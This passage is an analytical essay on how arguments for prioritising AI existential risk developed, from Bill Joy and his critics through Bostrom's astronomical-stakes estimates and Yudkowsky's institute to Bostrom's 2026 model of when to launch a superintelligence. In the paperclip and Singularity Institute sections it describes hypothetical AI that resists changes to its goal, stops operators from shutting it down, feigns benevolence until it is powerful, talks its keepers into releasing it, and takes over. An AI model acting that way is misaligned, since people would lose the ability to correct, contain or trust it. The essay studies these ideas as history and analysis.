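Joy's moral reasons were therefore independent of longtermism, and he published them eleven years before effective altruism had a name. His forecasts, however, drew heavily on Kurzweil and Moravec. Without them, he would have had little idea of what intelligent robots might do to people and might still have thought of such robots as science fiction. Nick Bostrom, who was starting to write about human extinction in the same years, was a transhumanist like Kurzweil and Moravec.

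### Society, ageing and fine-grained relinquishment

Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff (2000) that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, because change frightens them. That history is weak evidence about extinction, since nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, made a better objection in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision because he followed the technology and left out everything that society does to restrain it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had expected every house to have its own nuclear power plant, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours slowed nuclear power to a crawl. By 2000, opponents of genetically modified food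 were having a similar effect. Brown and Duguid wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, compared Joy with Thomas Malthus. Malthus's calculations implied that by 2000 the population would be 256 times as large, while food production would have grown only ninefold. In fact the population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. They also argued that replicators depend on their surroundings. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently can't spread, and artificial replicators would at first survive only in conditions that people control. Experts at an MIT conference had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people on a scale from zero to five, and their collective answer was zero.

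The comparison with nuclear power supports Joy as well as his critics. People restrained the industry partly because they saw what happened at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and they could learn from those accidents because society survived them. Brown and Duguid also conceded that Malthus's warning had helped to prevent the disaster he predicted, which is a good reason for Joy to give his own. Their view of robots now looks wrong. They doubted that machines could learn in any significant way, and thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language.

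The philosopher Max More replied on behalf of transhumanists in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He complained that Joy had ignored years of transhumanist writing, including work on "unfriendly AI". He thought six billion people would never agree to give up such useful technologies, so relinquishment would take the most powerful tools away from responsible people and leave them to everyone else. He also found relinquishment "ethically appalling", because the same technologies might cure diseases and even ageing, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity".

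More, like Joy, was arguing about people who were already alive. On those terms, whether a delay was worthwhile depends on how many deaths the new technologies could have prevented and how much the delay would have lowered the chance of extinction. Roughly 50 million people a year were dying at the time. If the technologies could have prevented all of those deaths, delaying them by ten years would have meant 500 million more deaths, equal to about 8 percent of the people then alive. The delay would have been worth it only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 8 percentage points. If the technologies could have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, 0.8 points would have been enough. More and Joy also had different values. More considered mere survival inadequate, and thought the search for knowledge might be worth pursuing even if it somewhat reduced our chances of survival.

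Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that he shared Joy's concerns, had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, and often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he thought that giving up a whole field would drive it underground, where terrorists might have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which nanotechnologists, for instance, could agree not to build anything that can replicate in a natural environment, or could make every replicator get its instructions from a secure central server. He offered no comparable rule for intelligent machines.

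Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that society can cope with things that copy themselves, since the damage they did was far smaller than the benefits of computers. He expected people to respond much more intensely to replicators that could kill on a large scale, but such a response helps only if it comes before someone releases the first one.

### From robots to influenza

Joy had doubts about his proposal even before the essay went on sale, when he told Markoff that he wasn't sure anyone could rein in commercial development. Three years later he told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he stood by everything he had written. By then he had left Sun and written two books, both unpublished. The first was a warning that he thought people no longer needed, and the second proposed remedies that he wasn't satisfied with. A short list of suggestions he published in the *Washington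 Post* had received less attention than he hoped. He still wanted scientists to take an oath and police themselves, but he thought it would take a catastrophe to persuade them.

By then he was more concerned with disease. In October 2005 he and Kurzweil wrote an article in the *New York Times* criticising the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome. Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* quotes their call for international agreements to limit such publications, a narrow form of relinquishment. But they also wanted "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. In 2000, Joy had thought such defences unworkable and had used the original Manhattan Project as a warning.

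The next year his venture-capital firm raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. Joy told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that insurance could make companies pay for the risks they create, making the most dangerous products too expensive to sell. He had already acknowledged a difficulty with this in a note to his own essay: no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. He also told Huang he didn't believe humanity would become extinct this century. Intelligent machines didn't come up in the interview.

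## Where did Bostrom and his contemporaries rely on astronomical stakes?

A case for working on AI risk has to explain why advanced AI would be dangerous and why people should deal with that danger before other problems. As the comparison with bednets showed, the case for priority may depend heavily on whether future lives count. An argument that machines could escape control doesn't have to involve future lives.

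Between 1998 and 2014, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote about why AI might be dangerous and why that danger might deserve priority, though not always in the same work. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which began in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To very different degrees, their works seem to attribute the danger to what machines might aim at and how powerful they might become, and to base its priority on everyone who might live in the future.

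### A ranking of disasters

Bostrom's 1998 paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" was about timing. It defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, which is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. In an April 2001 talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, Bostrom turned to what could go wrong. In the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wrote that he wanted "a better view of the threat picture". He thanked Bill Joy, among others, for discussing the paper with him.

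In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked eleven possible causes of sudden extinction in rough order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

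The programmers' mistake in this example is to turn a means into the machine's supreme goal. Wiener's war machine goes wrong in a similar way when it sacrifices the cities to win on points. Bostrom's argument needs only two premises, neither of which concerns people who haven't been born: that people might give a superintelligence the wrong goal, and that it would be powerful enough to achieve it.

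Bostrom's reasons for giving existential risks priority are more mixed. He lists four things that set them apart. People can't learn by trial and error from a disaster that ends everything. Their institutions and moral habits developed from dealing with smaller disasters. Protection benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Finally, if we count the welfare of future generations, the harm is "multiplied by another factor", whose size depends on how much we discount future benefits. Bostrom treats the harm to future people as an addition to an already serious problem, and he doesn't estimate how many of them there might be.

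Later in the paper he proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He thinks the "negative utility" of such a disaster is so enormous that avoiding one should dominate when we act out of concern for humankind as a whole. But he doesn't say how much of this comes from deaths and how much from the lost future.

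Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, though he considered the subject worth very serious attention even at about 1 percent. If the disaster killed all 6 billion people alive in 2002, a 1 percent chance of it would mean 60 million expected deaths, slightly more than a year's deaths from all causes at his figure of 150,000 a day. That surely deserves serious attention even if future lives aren't counted. At 25 percent, the expected deaths come to 1.5 billion, and the risk might also dominate other concerns. However, his 25 percent also covers disasters that kill nobody or that happen long after everyone now alive has died.

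If a country refused to help control a technology that would otherwise very probably destroy humankind, Bostrom thought a preemptive attack on that country could be a responsibility. His example was nanotechnology, but the reasoning could apply to AI. An attack that killed a million people would, on average, save more lives than it took if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by more than about 0.017 percentage points. The danger in his example is far greater than that, so one can reach his conclusion by counting only people alive today. If the danger were small or doubtful, the case for an attack would soon depend on future lives.

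*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom for setting the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", because a disaster that causes mass suffering without ending humanity or its potential doesn't qualify. Bostrom did say that such disasters could be extremely horrible, but he also called even the worst wars and plagues "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Someone who adopts his category therefore has a reason to rank disasters by how permanent they are, even without counting future lives.

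### Paperclips

Bostrom (2003) explained the danger of AI more fully the next year in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence need not have motives like ours, and that its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible. It would then turn first the Earth, and later growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

A machine like this would resist anyone who tried to change its goal. Bostrom reasons that if you want X above all, you won't turn yourself into someone who wants Y when doing so would make X less likely. A machine that starts out friendly should therefore stay friendly, and one that wants paperclips will keep wanting them. Good never explained why the machine in his story would prevent its operators from switching it off, and Bostrom's argument helps explain it.

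The machine could succeed because it would plan better than people and invent technologies they didn't have, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. Isolating it might not help if it could talk its keepers into letting it out, a point Vinge had made in 1993. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's experiments as preliminary evidence, but a person played the machine in them, so they are better evidence of how persuadable people are than of what a machine could do.

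Bostrom writes that "our entire future may hinge" on the choice of the machine's top goal. He thinks the consequences are so large that even a small chance of superintelligence arriving soon deserves serious consideration. He gives no population figures and doesn't mention people who would never be born. Most of the benefits he lists, such as an end to disease and poverty and an indefinite lifespan, would go to people already alive. He wants at least all humans to get a significant share.

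Bostrom advised building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He expected somebody to build it eventually, so people would have to face its risks anyway. If it came before advanced nanotechnology, it could also help them survive nanotechnology's risks. Suppose each technology carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive both risks, and their chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the risk from nanotechnology, their chance is 80 percent.

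This works only if hurrying doesn't make superintelligence much more dangerous. If haste raised its risk from 20 to 40 percent, the chance of survival would be 60 percent, and people would do better to wait. Bostrom's "with great care" therefore conflicts with his "as soon as possible," and he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other.

### Ten trillion lives a second

The astronomer Carl Sagan counted future lives before Bostrom did. Writing about nuclear war in 1983, he estimated that some 500 trillion people might be yet to come. The next year, Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996), the source of the 30 percent chance of human extinction that Joy cited, discussed the ethics of extinction as well as its causes, and Bostrom called it excellent.

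In *Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003, Bostrom used much larger numbers because he included the rest of the universe. He begins with stars that are shining where nobody lives. An advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people, so the longer humanity takes to settle space, the more of that energy is lost forever.

He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros, or ten trillion). He supposes that about 10¹⁰ biological people could live around an average star:

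10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people at any one time

If each person lives for a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, the loss from delay is

10²³ ÷ (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives per second

Bostrom says "over ten trillion", which is more than a thousand times the present population of the Earth, every second.

If computers could run conscious human minds, the number would be far larger. He assumes that a star could power 10⁴² computing operations per second and that a brain needs about 10¹⁷:

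10¹³ stars × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at any one time

Dividing again by the length of a life gives about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He sets aside a larger published estimate because it assumes people could use all the energy now going to waste, and no known technology comes close to that.

It might seem to follow that a utilitarian should speed up technology as much as possible. Bostrom argues for the opposite because humanity might never settle space at all. To see why, suppose that the stars stay usable for a billion years. At the biological rate of 10²¹ lives a year:

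- The whole future contains 10²¹ × 10⁹ = 10³⁰ lives.
- Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 10²⁸ lives.
- A delay of ten million years costs 10²¹ × 10⁷ = 10²⁸ lives.

Bostrom says that because galaxies last for several billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. The delays that people can realistically cause are closer to years or decades. On the same figures, a fifty-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by five millionths of a percentage point. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians.

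The number of people per star doesn't affect this comparison. If each star could support only a thousandth as many, the loss from delay would be a thousandth as large, and so would the loss from extinction. Knowing that the future could be very long is enough to choose safety over speed. The enormous population matters when Bostrom compares other good causes with settling space and says that few could match it.

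The argument also makes some moral assumptions. Future lives have to be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption because people usually think this of present lives. Welfare has to add up across people, so that one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many others are happy too. And a life in a million years has to count for about as much as a life today. (He considers separately what follows on a person-affecting view.)

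Bostrom thinks one can relax the assumptions about adding and discounting. If we also value diversity, for example, which might grow more slowly than the population, the conclusion can still hold as long as some significant part of what we value keeps adding up. He also says the argument allows "some degree" of discounting, but the degree must be tiny. At a constant 1 percent a year, an endless future is worth only about a hundred times its first year. Reducing risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about one year instead of ten million.

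*Astronomical Waste* never describes a dangerous machine. It discusses computers chiefly because conscious minds might live in them, and the technological singularity because it might let people now alive survive long enough to see space settled. Bostrom refers readers to his 2002 paper for particular dangers. A reader convinced by *Astronomical Waste* alone could work on preventing nuclear war as reasonably as on AI. To favor AI, the reader would also have to believe that it is a large part of the total risk and that people can do something about that risk, and the number of future lives isn't evidence for either belief.

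### What the Singularity Institute said

Yudkowsky's early work was mainly about the danger and how to avoid it. Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI* (2001) for further analysis of the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, and borrowed Yudkowsky's term "friendliness" for the goal that a superintelligence should have. By 2010 the institute had published a short statement of its whole case.

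*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) starts from Good's intelligence explosion and warns that machines may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. A superintelligence might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and if it found a use for that energy that served its goals better than keeping people alive, they probably wouldn't survive. The paper dismisses the idea that machines would rebel out of resentment, and the danger it describes doesn't require them to dislike anyone.

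This would happen only if the machine aimed to get as much of something as possible. One that aimed to make only a thousand paperclips would leave plenty of energy for everybody else. Yudkowsky and his colleagues think many AIs would tend to maximise some goal. They say an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because people would destroy it if they knew it was unsafe. If so, testing a machine while it is weak gives little reassurance. They also think machines might improve faster than people could develop safety measures, which was Wiener's worry about speed.

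Yudkowsky and colleagues explain why people should work on the problem without appealing to future generations. They begin with benefits that would matter to anyone, such as curing diseases and averting nuclear war. They admit they can't be confident human-level AI will arrive in the next few decades, but think the "size of the stakes" makes it best to prepare for the possibility. They rejected Joy's remedy because they thought AI's benefits and the advantage it would give over competitors would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

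At the end, they turn to the far future, writing that the first self-improving AIs may shape civilisations "on a much larger scale than one planet" and that at stake are "the values of future intelligences". This is a longtermist reason, but they don't say how many people would live in those civilisations. Earlier, they point out that an AI programmed with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. If such a machine took permanent control, it would be a lasting tyranny, which one can oppose without holding the impersonal view.

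Yudkowsky didn't always appeal to the future. In a 2008 essay that Bostrom later quoted, he complained that people "who would never dream of hurting a child" hear about an existential risk and remark that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive. He objected that they stop thinking of extinction as the deaths of actual children. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that one of the field's central questions is how to ensure that machines "do not harm humans and other morally relevant beings". A machine that killed everyone would fail this test regardless of how much unborn people matter.

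### Bigger numbers

Bostrom made his most explicit case for prioritizing existential risk prevention in a paper that first circulated under other titles. In December 2011 he called it *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity*. The journal *Global Policy* later published it as *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) repeats the maxipok rule with a small change of wording. The rule is now for people acting out of an "impersonal concern" rather than "out of concern for humankind as a whole", as it was in 2002. He also supplies the numbers that he left out of the 2002 version.

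Bostrom's smallest estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth. If a billion people can live here at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives. His largest estimate is 10⁵² lives, for minds running on computers throughout the part of the universe that people could reach. Even if this figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, he says, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives.

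His own figures actually give a larger answer:

10⁵² lives × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

So Bostrom understated his result by a factor of ten billion, but this makes no difference to the argument, because numbers this large overwhelm almost anything one compares them with. Some readers will see that as a strength, while others will distrust any method whose recommendations stay the same after an error of that size. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that infinite values and extremely small chances raise important unresolved problems.

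Bostrom raised the number again in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for a reading group, gives his estimate that the matter and energy people could eventually reach would support at least 10⁸⁵ computing operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ human lives. According to a passage reproduced in *nick bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, if one teardrop of joy represented all the happiness in one such life, the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for "a hundred billion billion millennia".

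| Work | What Bostrom counts | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| *Astronomical Waste*, 2003 | Biological people in the Virgo Supercluster | Over 10¹³ for each second of delay |
| *Astronomical Waste*, 2003 | Simulated minds in the Virgo Supercluster | About 10²⁹ for each second of delay |
| *Existential Risk Prevention*, 2013 | Biological people on Earth | 10¹⁶ in total |
| *Existential Risk Prevention*, 2013 | Biological people in the reachable universe | About 10³² in total (10³⁴ years of life) |
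| *Existential Risk Prevention*, 2013 | Simulated minds in the reachable universe | 10⁵² in total |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Simulated minds in the reachable universe | 10⁵⁸ in total |

The larger totals add less to the case than one might expect. Greaves and MacAskill later assumed that spending $100 on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that $100 saves 10,000 lives in expectation, 400,000 times as many as it would if spent on bednets. Raising the total to 10⁵⁸ doesn't change which cause saves more lives per dollar in expectation, but it means AI safety would still save more even if the spending had a vastly smaller effect.

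*Superintelligence* keeps the question of whether machines are dangerous fairly separate from the question of how much future lives matter. Bostrom argues that machines may improve themselves in a positive feedback loop, that one could become powerful enough to take over, and that researchers therefore need to be able to control what it values. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review is quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Whether he is right affects how likely a machine is to take over and kill everyone, but it doesn't depend on how many people might live in the future or whether they matter.

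Bostrom turns to the moral argument later in the book, where he compares a person-affecting perspective with an impersonal one, according to a blog's summary, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 14* (2020). In the book's last sentence he calls reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, but adds "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". He does not attach that qualification to his claim that a badly designed superintelligence would be dangerous.

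The following year, Bostrom (2015) gave a talk called *Astronomical stakes* at the conference Effective Altruism Global. By then the argument had an audience of people whose job was to choose between causes, and they cared as much about how the danger ranked against other causes as about the danger itself.

### Other reasons, and a rival priority

In the 2013 paper Bostrom also gave reasons to prevent existential catastrophe that don't require adding up future lives. The philosopher Robert Adams thought we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which includes science, the arts and our hopes for our grandchildren. Extinction would also frustrate many strong preferences of people now alive. Those people might have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, and most might vote to reduce the risk if they had considered it properly. Bostrom's simplest reason was that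 if small and large genocides are both wrong, killing everyone presumably is too.

These reasons justify concern, but they don't settle how much. Bostrom acknowledges this when he concludes that reducing existential risk is a "dominant priority" in many theories that judge actions by the total good they produce, and a "very important concern" in many others. Someone who follows Adams might put AI safety alongside preserving libraries or fighting poverty, with no rule for choosing among them.

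Even people who count future lives can reject maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects that people can improve the long-run future in ways other than avoiding catastrophe. Suppose that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and that a typical surviving future has half the value of the best possible one. Raising that value to 60 percent of the best would do as much good as raising the chance of survival to 96 percent. Maxipok excludes the first option, which would be justified only if nearly all futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless.

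### When the danger itself depends on values

The pattern also fails because some of the dangers Bostrom attributes to AI are dangers only if one cares about the future in a certain way.

Bostrom calls one kind of existential catastrophe a "flawed realization", in which humanity develops mature technology but uses it badly. In his example, unconscious machines replace people, as in Good's zombie world. If the machines kill people to bring this about, everyone can see the harm. But suppose they take over gradually, people live comfortably, and each generation chooses to have fewer children until there are none. Nobody dies early, so people who hold a strict person-affecting view would see no loss, just as in Parfit's thousand-year example. On the impersonal view, it is one of the worst things that could happen. Whether these machines count as dangerous therefore depends on one's moral view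 as well as on the machines' goals and abilities.

By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, not only our species. So if machines killed every human being and then filled the galaxy with happy, conscious minds of their own, this might not count as an existential catastrophe. Fredkin, who wanted to make the future more secure for human beings, would very likely have disagreed.

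At one point in the same paper, Bostrom mixes the question of how likely a catastrophe is with the question of how bad it would be. He suggests that the best reason to regard the risk in the coming centuries as significant may be "the extreme magnitude of the values at stake". His next sentence shows he meant that even a small probability can matter in practice. But the quoted phrase could also be read as saying that a catastrophe is likely because it would be so bad, which would be a mistake, since an expensive house isn't more likely to burn down than a cheap one. A reader could easily conclude that the case for the danger itself depends on the number of future lives.

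Whether fast or slow progress is the threat can depend on how one values the future. In 2002 Bostrom noted that many people very much want not to die, and that advanced technology might one day let them live far longer. If a desirable future has to include most of the people now alive, a perfectly safe transition to that technology eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead. He left the question open, calling it "a profound axiological problem", and returned to it in 2026.

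## What remains of the case if future generations are left out?

*Astronomical Waste*, the 2003 paper in which Bostrom told utilitarians to make existential risk their first four priorities, also has a short passage for readers who don't count lives that might never begin. On their view, he wrote, extinction is bad only for people who exist anyway. It would cut short about 6 billion lives by an average of 40 years each:

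6 billion × 40 years = 240 billion years of life

Bostrom called this a large disaster, but thought it was on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who holds this view should regard reducing existential risk as "very important but not completely dominating".

On the impersonal view, 240 billion years of life is almost nothing compared with humanity's possible future. The smallest of Bostrom's later estimates of that future is 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, or 10¹⁸ years of life, which is about four million times as much. If people could settle the whole Virgo Supercluster, delaying settlement by one ten-thousandth of a second would lose more years of life than killing everyone alive in 2003.

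If future generations are left out, work on AI risk has to be judged like any other cause. Suppose the chance of extinction in the next ten years is 1 percent, which makes the expected loss 2.4 billion years of life. If hunger and preventable disease kill 10 million people a year, and each would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the loss over the same decade is 4 billion years of life. These numbers are close enough that the choice depends on what the money could achieve, as in the comparison with bednets. Bostrom thought it would depend on where the donor is best placed to help.

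### Living long enough to benefit

Bostrom then argued that 40 years might be far too low. If technology could halt ageing, some people now alive might survive to see humanity settle space, and he thought it unwise to put the chance of this below 1 percent. He imagined such people living for perhaps billions of subjective years. A 1 percent chance of a billion more years adds 10 million expected years, so the expected total can be large even if future generations are left out.

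This argument works only if the billionth year of a life is worth about as much as the first. Bostrom noted that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, but thought that longer lives and greater mental powers might not lose their value the way extra money does.

The prospect of a very long life makes extinction much worse for people now alive. It also gives them a reason to hurry, because they have to survive until life-extending technology arrives. Bostrom wrote that someone who counts future lives should always choose safety over speed. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

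### Surgery or Russian roulette

Twenty-three years later, Bostrom (2026) did this weighing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when people should launch a superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He was responding to calls for a halt, including a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will certainly die before long without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Max More had objected to Bill Joy's proposal of relinquishment on similar grounds in 2000.

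Bostrom's simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, he supposes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

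(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. At a risk of 90 percent, for example, the average person can expect 140 more years, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches.

If a superintelligence could extend the average remaining life to only 60 years, the threshold would fall to about 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if those years were also twice as good as life is now.

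The higher threshold excludes future generations but still depends on the far future. The people who would enjoy the 1,400 years are already alive, but about 93 percent of those years come more than a century from now, which is the far future as Greaves and MacAskill define it. If we count only the years that people would live in the next century, the threshold drops from 97 to about 62 percent. That is still high, but it is the figure that applies to someone who cares only about the next hundred years.

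### How long to wait

Besides launching the machine now or never, people can wait while researchers make it safer. Bostrom's next model calculates how long they should wait.

Suppose that the risk of launching today is 50 percent and that it falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by five percentage points. One person in 40 dies during that year, and each of them had an even chance of surviving a launch and living for centuries, so their deaths are equivalent to about 1.25 points of risk. The first year of waiting is clearly worthwhile. But each further year lowers the risk by less, and the people who die during it would have had a better chance of surviving a launch than those who died the year before.

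Bostrom finds the point where the two balance with the formula

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *t* is the best delay in years, *p* is today's risk, *r* is the rate at which the risk declines (0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year), *m*₀ is the present death rate of 1/40, and *m*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. In the example, the best delay is 9.4 years, after which the launch still has about a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

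On this model, waiting fifty years for a nearly safe launch would be worse for people now alive than launching today at a risk of 50 percent. If they launched today, they could expect to live 700 more years on average, and if they waited 9.4 years, about 910. If they waited fifty years, the risk would be below 0.3 percent, but about 71 percent of them would already have died, and the average would be only about 430.

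Bostrom's results change if people care less about later years. The table shows some of the optimal delays he calculates, with no discount and with a discount of 3 percent a year.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, no discount | Best delay, 3 percent discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | A tenth | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20 percent | A tenth | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | A tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
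| 80 percent | A tenth | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50 percent | Half | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 50 percent | A hundredth | Launch now | 29.1 years |
| 80 percent | A hundredth | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 50 percent | None | Launch now | Never launch |

(One cell of Bostrom's own table is wrong. For a 95 percent risk that falls by a hundredth a year he prints 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

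Long delays are best only when the risk is high and researchers reduce it at a moderate pace. If they reduce it very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if they make almost no progress, waiting achieves little.

Discounting matters most when progress is slow. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 years now, while the 40 years that people already expect are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching therefore falls from 97 to 44 percent. Discounting can also favour an early launch if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If it were twice as good, the 11.3 years in the third row would shrink to 6.7.

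Bostrom left the impersonal view for future work, but his 2003 paper gives an idea of how different the answer would be. In it, he argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. If we apply that rate to the same example and ignore other existential risks in the meantime, the best delay is about 170 years, when the risk from launching would be roughly one in a hundred million. On the person-affecting view, people should launch after nine years at a risk of 19 percent.

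People who leave out future generations should still care a great deal about safety. Bostrom is impatient for superintelligence because he assumes it could give everyone alive 1,400 years of life. On that assumption, each percentage point that researchers take off the risk at launch adds an expected 14 years to each person's life. That is 35 times the gain if a superintelligence couldn't extend anyone's life, which would be about five months.

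### What Bostrom says he hasn't shown

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He limits it to what he calls mundane considerations, leaving out topics such as infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds. He also notes that people may care about future generations, so what is best for their own survival may not be what they want overall.

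The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not be able to wait, while healthy young people can wait longer. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of public policy do, would favour an earlier launch. Someone who believes that about seventy years makes a full life, and that more years add little, would favour a later one. Bostrom rejects this belief because he suspects it comes from the poor health and loneliness that often accompany old age now.

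Nobody can simply set the date when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research underground or into the military, or becoming permanent. If governments stopped AI development but chips and algorithms kept improving, progress could be explosive once it resumed. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until people can build a superintelligence, then pause before fully deploying it, because researchers could learn most about its safety by testing the actual system. In his models this pause often lasts from a few months to a few years.

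This advice requires someone to have the time and the will to stop at the last moment. Bostrom acknowledges that a company can pause only for as long as its lead over its competitors, and that current leads are a matter of months.

### Objections and replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who names Bostrom as one of the strongest influences on his view of AI, found Bostrom's paper shocking. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the passage that restricts the paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because if anyone objects that the recommendations are reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for publishing this analysis now and leaving one that includes future people for later, when a misaligned machine may already have killed everyone.

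Häggström, who himself cares about future generations, also objects that the models measure how long and how well people live but largely ignore what they want. He suspects that most ordinary people, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom similarly concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He adjusts for this by valuing later years somewhat less than earlier ones, which lengthens the best delay only modestly.

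Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom's own analogy, in which everyone is the patient, supports Häggström, because a surgeon who is sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still has to ask the patient.

Other readers made similar criticisms online, and Bostrom answered several of them. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but it might be part of a more plausible view, so it was worth finding out what it implies. When a critic argued that no society should base decisions on it, he replied that governments already decide on a narrower basis, since they spend far more on their own citizens than on foreigners or people in the distant future. His earlier papers had explored the impersonal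 view in the same way, and he pointed out that governments follow that view even less. He accepted that people would probably quote the paper without its qualifications.

These replies are a fair defence of writing the paper but a weaker defence of its surgery analogy. In the conclusion, he offers the analogy as the appropriate way to think about superintelligence, without adding that whether it is appropriate depends on whose lives one counts.

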